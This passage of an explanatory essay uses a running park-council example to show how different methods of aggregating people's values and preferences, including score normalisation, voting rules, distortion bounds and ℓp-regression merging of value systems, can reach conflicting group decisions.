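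How much this matters depends on the council's aim. d'Aspremont and Gevers distinguish political decisions, which have to accept people's preferences as they are, from attempts to judge which outcome is better. 0–1 scaling is a reasonable voting procedure if the council wants everyone to have an equal say, but if it wants to know how well a rule serves people's values, the scaling assumes in advance who has more at stake.

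### Equalising the spread

Another method divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, so that everyone's scores vary equally. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defended it in 2020 as the best way to give everyone an equal say. It has the advantage of using all of a person's scores, while 0–1 scaling sets the scale by the best and worst alone.

This makes the result depend on how often similar options appear on the list. Suppose Ana scores the entry fee at −0.2 and Ben scores it at −0.4. Under both methods, the lead rule and the dusk rule tie. Now suppose a clerk lists the dusk rule twice, in different wordings. Ana's preference for the lead rule over the dusk rule becomes 1.41 standard deviations and Ben's opposite preference becomes 1.21, so the lead rule wins. If the clerk lists the lead rule twice instead, the two figures swap and the dusk rule wins. Neither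 duplicate affects 0–1 scaling. Copies can share a single weight, but then someone has to decide which options count as copies, and real proposals often overlap only in part.

Equalising the spread also has the drawback that Hausman identified. If Ana really has more at stake than Ben in all three options, dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference.

### One table for everybody

A more promising approach is to score everyone by the same observable facts. If safety is measured in dog bites and quiet in decibels, nobody has to compare Ana's feelings with Ben's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that comparing people's resources, or what they are able to do, may be morally less problematic than comparing how fully they get what they want.

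Suppose the council agrees on the following satisfaction numbers. (Dogs on leads bark more.)

| Rule | Safety | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Lead rule | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Dusk rule | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If Ana's weights are 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for quiet, and Ben's are 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted sums equal the scores they gave the two rules at the start, and the lead rule wins 0.5 to 0.4.

The table fixes the units of safety and quiet, but not how much these units matter to Ana compared with Ben. In value learning, the rule that each person's weights add up to one settles that without any evidence, and the result depends on the units chosen. Suppose the council measures quiet in a unit half as large, which doubles the quiet scores to −0.4 and 0.4. To keep each person's trade-offs the same, the weights on quiet must halve, so Ana's weights become 0.8 and 0.1, and Ben's become 0.1 and 0.45. Rescaling each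 pair to add up to one multiplies Ana's scores by 1.11 and Ben's by 1.82, because halving the weight on quiet reduced Ben's total more.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead rule | 0.67 | −0.18 | 0.48 |
| Dusk rule | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The dusk rule now wins, although neither resident has changed their mind and the weights still add up to one. This rescaling is harmless for a single person, but when scores are added across people, it amounts to choosing r.

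Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a score called coherence to measure how well a shared grounding fits a society. For each value, they take pairs of courses of action and count how often an agent ranks a pair differently from the society. They average the share of disagreements over the agents and subtract it from 1. For safety, a coherence of 1 shows that everyone agrees on which of two actions is safer, but it isn't evidence that they agree on how much safer it is, or that a given gain in safety matters equally to all of them. The researchers use the shared grounding to compare value systems and to sort people into groups, which doesn't require adding up people's scores. Using their learned weights to compute a group total would require more evidence.

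### An impartial observer

The remaining approach is to ask someone to judge. Arrow considered judgements that compare being oneself in one situation with being someone else in another, which he called extended sympathy, according to d'Aspremont and Gevers. William Vickrey, John Harsanyi and John Rawls each imagined an observer who doesn't know which member of society he will turn out to be. Such an observer would have to imagine living Ana's life, with Ana's concerns, and then Ben's, and could therefore say how many of Ana's points one of Ben's is worth.

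Harsanyi also proved a theorem that strongly supports adding utilities without relying on the observer, but it leaves r open. Suppose each person's preferences over lotteries fit expected utility, the group's preferences do too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody is. Then, provided that people's preferences vary independently enough, the group's ranking must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, because doubling Ben's utilities and halving his weight leaves the sum the same.

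The trouble with observers is that they can disagree. Harsanyi thought that people would share one fundamental preference if they set aside their personal characteristics. D'Aspremont and Gevers leave it to their readers to decide whether such a preference, if it exists, would prevent severe disagreement among observers.

Suppose one observer says that one of Ben's points is worth one of Ana's, and another says it is worth two. The first would choose the lead rule and the second the dusk rule. The mean of their answers is 1.5, which favours the dusk rule. If they instead said how many of Ben's points one of Ana's is worth, their answers would be 1 and 0.5. The mean would then be 0.75, which makes one of Ben's points worth 4/3 points of Ana's, and the rules would tie. The geometric mean makes one of Ben's points worth √(1 × 2), or about 1.41, points of Ana's whichever way the question is put.

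Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studied this problem in general. If the observers' comparisons are on a ratio scale, mild conditions require raising each to some power and multiplying the results, much like a geometric mean. If the observers can compare only levels and differences, the only way to merge their views is to follow one observer. That observer is then a dictator, which is the result in Arrow's theorem that the observers were meant to help the council avoid.

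But the council doesn't always need an exact rate. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) proposes a model in which some comparisons between people are possible and others are not. In the park, any observer who puts r below 4/3 would choose the lead rule. If all the observers' answers lie between 0.5 and 1.2, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If their answers range from 1 to 2, the council should report that its evidence doesn't settle the matter.

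### What rankings alone can cost

Councils often have only rankings, because rankings are easy to collect. Suppose that the rankings reflect numbers that are comparable across people, and that the council wants the option with the highest total. In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure, called distortion, of how much the council can lose by not knowing the numbers. For given rankings, distortion is the total for the best option divided by the total for the option that the voting rule picks, in the worst case over all the numbers that fit the rankings. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always picks the best option.

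Without further assumptions, the loss has no limit, since one person's numbers could be a million times as large as everybody else's. Researchers usually assume that each person's scores are non-negative and add up to one. Suppose 100 residents rank the two park rules, and 51 prefer the lead rule, so it wins the majority vote. In the worst case, those 51 hardly care and score both rules about 0.5, while the other 49 score the dusk rule 1 and the lead rule 0. The totals are about 25.5 for the lead rule and 74.5 for the dusk rule, a ratio of 2.9. As the vote gets closer to even, the ratio approaches 3.

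Ana and Ben have opposite rankings, so the worst-case distortion is 3 whichever rule the council picks. Tossing a coin lowers it to 1.5. Their scores for the two rules add up to 2 in total, so the coin toss gives an expected total of 1, while the better rule can have at most 1.5.

More options make the loss much worse. Suppose each of ten options is the favourite of ten residents, and a tie-break picks the entry fee. In the worst case, the fee's supporters score every option 0.1 and nobody else gives the fee anything, so its total is 10 × 0.1 = 1. Another option might get 1 from each of its ten supporters, 0.5 from each of the 80 residents who rank it second, and 0.1 from each of the fee's ten supporters, for a total of 51. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the worst case grows with the square of the number of options for every voting rule that doesn't use chance. For rules that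 do, Soroush Ebadian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the best possible distortion grows only with the square root of that number.

Another line of research replaces scores with distances. People and options are points in a space, and everyone prefers the nearer option. The triangle inequality limits how much people's distances can differ. In a 2020 paper, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a voting rule that always picks an option whose total distance from people is at most three times the smallest possible, however many options there are. No rule that avoids randomness can guarantee a lower ratio. For rules that use randomness, Moses Charikar, Prasanna Ramakrishnan and colleagues later showed that the lowest ratio that can be guaranteed is between about 2.11 and 2.75.

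These bounds assume that scores can be compared across people. Scores that add up to one put everyone on a common unit by assumption, as the weights in value learning do, and distances in a single space also share a unit. Under these assumptions, distortion measures the benefit of asking people for more detail. Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues found that asking each person a few numerical questions, in addition to the ranking, can sharply reduce the worst-case loss, which helps designers who can't ask people to score everything. Distortion figures are worst cases, so a typical vote will lose much less.

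### Values first or people first

Plain means give the same group score whether the council combines each person's values first or combines the people on each value first, as Sierra and colleagues point out. The scores form a table with a row for each person and a column for each value, and the sum is the same whether the rows or the columns are added first. This also holds for weighted scores if everyone shares one satisfaction table. The mean of Ana's and Ben's weights is 0.45 for safety and 0.55 for quiet, which gives the lead rule a score of 0.45 × 0.8 − 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.25. That is also the mean of their separate scores, 0.6 and −0.1.

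The order starts to matter when people differ both in what they care about and in what they get. Suppose the council divides the park in two, making Ana's end safe and Ben's end quiet.

| Person | Weight on safety | Weight on quiet | Safety | Quiet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Combining values first gives the divided park a mean score of 0.72. Combining people first gives a mean satisfaction of 0.4 on safety and 0.4 on quiet, so the score is 0.4 whatever weights the group uses. A plan that gives everyone 0.5 on both values would score lower than the divided park if values are combined first, but higher if people are combined first. This is because the people-first score doesn't reflect whether the council provided quiet to the person who wants it.

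The gap is even larger for an egalitarian council that uses the worst-off rule for people and a weighted sum for values. If it combines values first, the lower of the two scores is 0.72. If it combines people first, the lowest satisfaction on each value is 0, so the total is 0. The order would again make no difference if the council took the minimum at both steps, because the result would be the smallest number in the table.

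Combining each person's scores across values first, then across people, is usually better when the aim is to respect each person's priorities. Combining across people first makes sense when a value belongs to the group as a whole, as clean air does, or when the members have already agreed on common weights.

Possible futures raise the same issue. Peter Diamond gave a well-known example in 1967, and d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss a later version of it. Suppose the council is giving out allotments in a park and can toss a coin to decide which of two residents gets one. An allotment is worth 1 to either resident, and the council uses the worst-off rule.

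| Policy | Heads (Ana, Ben) | Tails (Ana, Ben) | Score with futures first | Score with people first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana always gets the allotment | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The coin decides who gets it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The coin decides whether both get one or neither does | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the council combines futures first, it averages each person's scores over heads and tails and then takes the lower average. This rewards giving both residents a fair chance, but it gives the second and third policies the same score. If the council combines people first, it takes the lower score in each future and then averages. This rewards equal results but gives no credit for a fair chance. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, many people prefer the third policy to the second and the second to the first, and neither order alone produces that ranking. Elchanan Ben-Porath,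 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed averaging the scores from the two orders, which gives 0, 0.25 and 0.5. With a plain sum over people, all three policies would score 1 in either order, so a council that uses the mean can't express a preference for a fair chance or for an equal result.

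## Merging several value systems into one

To add up the residents' scores, the council needs a score from each person for every rule. It could instead merge their value systems into one and give it to a shared agent, such as the park's booking software, which could then judge requests that no resident has seen.

Adding scores can lead to a different choice than merging value systems. Suppose a third resident, Ines, joins Ana and Ben, and all three accept the council's satisfaction numbers for the park. The lead rule scores 0.8 on safety and −0.2 on quiet, and the dusk rule scores 0.2 on both.

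| Resident | Weight on safety | Weight on quiet | Lead rule | Dusk rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ines | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

The lead rule has the higher total, 0.66 against 0.60. But if the council merges the value systems by taking the middle weight on safety, which is Ines's 0.36, the agent scores the rules as Ines does and chooses the dusk rule. It would choose the lead rule only if the merged weight on safety were above 0.4.

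The mean weight is 0.42, so merging by the mean favours the lead rule, as adding the scores does. These two methods always agree when everyone shares one satisfaction table, but other ways of merging can differ from the sum. Here the median weight favours the dusk rule, which two residents prefer, whereas the sum also counts how much Ana gains from the lead rule.

### Merging rankings

If people have only ranked their values, the council can merge the rankings with a voting rule. Lisowski and colleagues use the Borda count to merge three experts' rankings on the diesel ban. In each ranking, a value gets one point for every value ranked below it.

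| Value | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic viability | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Social fairness | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Environmental responsibility | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Infrastructure efficiency | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The merged ranking puts social fairness above environmental responsibility, so the objection that artisans can't afford new cars defeats the argument for a ban.

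The experts didn't have to say how much more one value matters than another, but the Borda count treats every step down a ranking as equally large, both within one ranking and between people. Suppose the list also includes heritage and convenience, which no argument in the debate appeals to. Experts 1 and 3 rank them last, and Expert 2 ranks them between environmental responsibility and social fairness. Environmental responsibility now gets 10 points and social fairness 9, so the artisans' objection fails, even though each expert still accepts the same attacks as before.

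Lisowski and colleagues prove that a rule can avoid this problem only if it orders any two values solely by how people rank those two. By Arrow's theorem, with three or more values, any such rule that also respects unanimous views must follow one person's ranking. They note exceptions, such as debates in which every pair of values is opposed in some attack, because the attacks each expert accepts then reveal her whole ranking.

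The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with people's own rankings. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) mentions it as a ready-made way to merge complete rankings. For the three experts, it gives the same order as the Borda count, with five disagreements, and adding heritage and convenience doesn't change the order of the other four values. In general, though, adding values can change the order of the others when majority preferences form a cycle.

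The experts could also vote on each attack and ignore the rankings. A majority vote gives the same result as the first Borda count in the diesel debate, but in other debates it can produce a verdict that no ranking justifies. Suppose arguments A, B and C appeal to the values a, b and c respectively, and A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A. Three experts rank the values a, c, b; b, a, c; and c, b, a. Each attack succeeds for only one expert, so the majority rejects all three attacks. No single ranking can make all three fail, because b would have to rank above a, c above b, and a above c.

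### How p changes the merged weight

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) merges numbers instead of rankings. Each person rates their preference between every pair of values from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. They also rate every action under every value from −1 to 1, with separate numbers for performing the action and for not performing it.

Write xᵢⱼ for person i's number on item j, zⱼ for the group's number, and sᵢ for the person's influence. The method chooses the group's numbers to minimise

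(Σᵢ sᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢⱼ − zⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where p is at least 1 and determines how much large disagreements count. The authors show that this is a standard problem called ℓp-regression, which lets them use an existing algorithm for any p.

When the group is merging a single number and everyone has equal influence, one can think of each person as pulling the group's number towards their own with a force proportional to distance^(p−1). When p is 1, everyone pulls equally hard, so the number settles at the median. When p is 2, the force is proportional to the distance, so the number settles at the mean. As p grows, the pull of the people furthest away increasingly outweighs the rest, and the number approaches the midpoint between the two extremes. The table applies this to the three residents' weights on safety.

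| p | Merged weight on safety | Sum of disagreements | Largest disagreement | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.44 | Dusk rule |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.38 | Lead rule |
| Infinite | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.35 | Lead rule |

The choice changes when p is about 1.7. At p = 3, the merged weight is already 0.445.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the merger with p = 1 utilitarian and the merger with infinite p egalitarian. These names are misleading because the method measures distances between people's numbers, not how well people fare. In the park example, the "utilitarian" merger selects the dusk rule, although the lead rule has the higher total score.

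*A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) combines several values of p in one objective. It reports that earlier combinations leaned heavily towards p = 1 and corrects this by re-weighting. They probably did so because the sum of disagreements is never smaller than the largest single disagreement, and so tends to dominate an unweighted mixture.

### Whose units the weights use

Averaging weights assumes that everyone's weights refer to the same units of satisfaction. Suppose Ben gave his weights with motorway noise in mind, while Ana was thinking of barking dogs. Their weights on quiet are then exchange rates in different units, so their average has no clear meaning.

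A shared table solves that problem. Making each person's weights add up to one is still a choice, though, and it makes the result depend on the units, as it did when the council added the residents' scores. If the council again halves the unit for quiet, the weights on safety become 0.89, 0.18 and 0.53, and the agent needs a merged safety weight above 0.57 to choose the lead rule. The mean is 0.53 and the midpoint between the extremes is 0.54, so the agent now chooses the dusk rule with either one.

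Taking the median weight leads to the dusk rule in either unit. With two values, changing a unit keeps people in the same order on each weight, so the same person stays in the middle. With three or more values, the order can change, because a person's rescaled weight on one value also depends on how they divide the rest among the others.

Median weights may also not add up to one. Abia Alonso (2025), in a master's thesis on merging value systems, gives the example of three people who each put all their weight on a different value. The median weight on each value is 0, and the midpoint between the extremes is 0.5, so the weights total 0 or 1.5. The algorithm therefore needs a separate constraint that the weights add up to one.

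### Thirty-four countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrate their method with the European Values Study survey. They build a value system for each of 34 countries from two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its citizens who say that religion is important in their lives, which ranges from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. They use religious citizens' opinions to judge the two actions with respect to religiosity, and other citizens' opinions to judge them with respect to permissiveness.

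| Merged number | p = 1, equal influence | p = 1, influence by population | Infinite p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for religiosity over permissiveness | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.580 |
| Adoption, judged by religiosity | −0.288 | 0.007 | −0.158 |
| Divorce, judged by religiosity | 0.013 | 0.123 | 0.029 |
| Adoption, judged by permissiveness | −0.054 | 0.187 | −0.077 |
| Divorce, judged by permissiveness | 0.318 | 0.503 | 0.234 |

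At p = 1, weighting countries by population puts permissiveness first because large countries such as Germany and France prefer it. When p is infinite, population makes no difference because only the largest disagreement matters. The preference of 0.58 is midway between Czechia's and Georgia's.

At p = 1, with 34 countries of equal influence, any number between the two middle countries' scores, 0.48 for Lithuania and 0.51 for Russia, minimises the sum of disagreements. The data therefore don't settle which value comes first in this case, although the paper treats 0.504 as a slight preference for religiosity.

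The merged judgements are also not unique when p is infinite. Countries disagree most about adoption as judged by permissiveness, where Azerbaijan is at −0.85 and Iceland at 0.70, so the largest gap between a merged judgement and a country's can't be smaller than 0.775. Every other merged judgement can vary as long as its gaps don't exceed 0.775. The merged judgement of divorce by permissiveness could be anything from about −0.02 to 0.33, so it could be negative or positive.

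Albania's preference figure of 0.72 means that 72% of Albanians call religion important. It doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers religiosity to permissiveness, so a country of mildly religious people could have the same figure as one with a fervent majority. The example is meant only to illustrate the method, not to give realistic insights about Europe. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri et al., 2024) adds a method for estimating individual value systems before merging them.

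### When people disagree about what a value means

Lera-Leri and colleagues merge the judgements of actions first and then, separately, the preferences between values. This approach can give the opposite result from adding scores, even at p = 2, where every merged number is a mean.

Suppose the council is considering cameras in the park, which have no effect on quiet. Ana thinks that cameras make the park safer and judges them at 0.5. Ben thinks that they would drive away the regulars who keep an eye on the place, and judges them at −0.7. Ana's weight on safety is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.1, so their scores are 0.40 and −0.07, and the sum favours cameras. If the council instead merges the two value systems by averaging, the weight on safety is 0.45 and the judgement is −0.1, so the agent scores the cameras at −0.045 and rejects them. This happens because averaging the judgements gives Ben as much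 say as Ana about what makes a park safe, even though he hardly cares about safety.

Abia and colleagues describe two people who both rank security first, although one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. The merged system also ranks security first, but its judgement of guns may suit neither person. Abia and colleagues recommend merging personal judgements only when people differ a little. When people hold opposite views, everyone should use one agreed set of judgements, and a contested value can be split into narrower ones, such as public security and private security. A merged system could also leave out any value on which the judgements vary too widely.

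They add that preferences between values can be compared directly only when people share the judgements, which is also why Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require a shared grounding.

### Matching decisions instead of weights

If a merged value system is meant for making decisions, the council can try to match people's decisions directly. Abia Alonso's method finds the weights that bring the group's scores for the available actions as close as possible to each person's own scores, again with a choice of p. He proves that, when people share judgements, this method gives the same weights as merging people's weights directly if p is 2, or if there are only two people or two values.

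In his example of a difference, three people care only about individual freedom, the environment and efficient transport, respectively. The only action is commuting by private car, which scores 1 on freedom and −1 on the other two values. Merging the weights gives each value a weight of a third, whatever p is. Matching the scores gives freedom a weight of 0 when p is 1, a third when p is 2, and a half when p is infinite. The group's scores for commuting by car for these three values of p are −1, −0.33 and 0.

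According to the thesis, matching scores gives a unique set of weights whenever p is above 1, but its example is an exception. At p = 2, weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 0 also score the car at −0.33, because the weights of the environment and efficient transport can't be told apart from one action. If the agent later has to judge a new motorway, which may score differently on those two values, its decision will depend on an arbitrary split of weight between them.

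The same problem affects the thesis's larger test, which uses 36 European countries, four values and two actions. At infinite p, permissiveness gets 21.5% of the weight when the method merges weights and 9.0% when it matches scores. But two scores can't determine four weights, even if the weights must add up to one, so 9.0% is one of many weights that match the scores equally well. Matching scores is still a sensible aim when the list of actions is complete, because any weights that produce the same scores are then equally acceptable.

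### Choosing p for a public budget

Abia and colleagues apply their guidelines to participatory budgeting, in which citizens propose and vote on ways to spend part of a public budget. In Paris, 137,622 people, about 6.5% of the population, took part in 2023. A merged value system could represent the people who didn't vote.

They suggest p = 1 for populations that largely agree, or where the organisers want to limit the influence of outliers. A higher p gives more influence to people far from the rest. Their example is a proposal to replace stairs with ramps, which matters greatly to a few people and would rarely win a vote. For a city where richer people vote more often, they suggest that an intermediate p could offset the bias.

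However, the effect of p depends only on how far someone's numbers are from the group's, which needn't reflect their income or need. The influence numbers sᵢ correct for low turnout more directly, since the city can raise them for any under-represented group. A high p also lets people gain influence by exaggerating. If Ben claims to give safety no weight, the mean falls from 0.42 to 0.39 and the agent switches to the dusk rule, while the median stays at 0.36.

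Abia and colleagues also consider replacing the calculation with discussion, in which people can change their minds and compromise voluntarily. This avoids having to put different people's numbers on the same scale. But discussion takes time, dominant voices or pressure to agree can distort it, and the same people might reach a different result on another day.

### Several agreements instead of one

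*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) lets agents form several groups, each with its own merged value system. Each agent has a table of judgements, weights that add up to one, and separate limits on disagreement for the table and the weights. The groups form in repeated rounds.

1. Two agents form a link if their tables and their weights are both close enough to satisfy the stricter agent's limits.
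2. Each agent moves its numbers towards those of the agents it is linked to, and also back towards its own original numbers. The pull back weakens over time.
3. Agents drop links that now exceed the limits and form new links with agents that have come within them.

Eventually all the agents in a linked group have the same numbers. These maximise the sum of the members' utilities. If wⱼ is an agent's own weight on value j and zⱼ is the group's, the agent's utility for the group's weights is

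−Σⱼ ((zⱼ − wⱼ) / (1 − wⱼ))².

The denominator increases the penalty for changing an agent's weight on a value that the agent cares about more. It also increases the penalty for changing the weights of people whose weights are lopsided. If Ana, Ben and Ines formed one group, the merged weight on safety would be 0.25, far below the mean of 0.42. Ben's original weights would account for 73% of the result, because he puts 0.9 on quiet. The formula thus compares how much different people mind compromise, without any evidence that Ben minds it more than Ana does.

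The limits are supposed to stop a group from settling too far from any member's own value system, but the linking rule uses only the current distance between agents. Suppose five agents have weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on one of two values, and their limits allow links only between neighbours on this list. Through these links, all five can converge on 0.5. The first and last agents would then be 0.4 from where they started, which is twice the gap between neighbours and more than their limits allow.

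In the experiments, the researchers gave every agent the same limits, based on the distances between all pairs of agents, instead of letting agents choose their own. They also let every agent see every other agent, so the experiments don't test the privacy that the researchers present as an advantage of a decentralised method.

| Limits set at | Groups among 876 Dutch participants | Groups among 36 countries |
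|---|---|---|
| First quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not run |

The Dutch participants had evaluated six energy policies for the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. An earlier study had inferred five values from their reasons, including cost-effectiveness and self-determination, and ranked these values for each person. The new method needs weights, so the distances between participants depend partly on how the ranks were converted. With the strictest limits, most of the 45 groups were tiny, and many had one member. With eight groups, becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands was the best option for one group and the worst for another.

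One of the two groups of countries is mostly Eastern European, plus Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religiosity. The other is mostly Western European and leans towards permissiveness. The paper reports that the religious group judged both divorce and adoption more favourably. The labels are presumably swapped, because in the figures of Lera-Leri and colleagues, religious Georgia judges both actions negatively and permissive Sweden judges both positively.

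Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report substantially higher utilities than ℓp-regression achieves with its single merged system. Much of this improvement comes from the grouping itself, because smaller groups fit their members better, and an agent alone in a group has the highest possible utility. A fairer comparison would apply ℓp-regression within each of the same groups.

The groups also depend on the units used to measure satisfaction. In the park example, Ines's weight on safety differs from Ben's by 0.26 and from Ana's by 0.44, so she is closer to Ben. If the council measured quiet in a unit a quarter as large, the weights on safety would become 0.94 for Ana, 0.31 for Ben and 0.69 for Ines, and Ines would be closer to Ana.

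The researchers suggest that the municipality could offer different policies in areas where one group predominates. That works only if the areas can have separate policies. A park that everyone shares can have only one closing time, so the council would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's value system.
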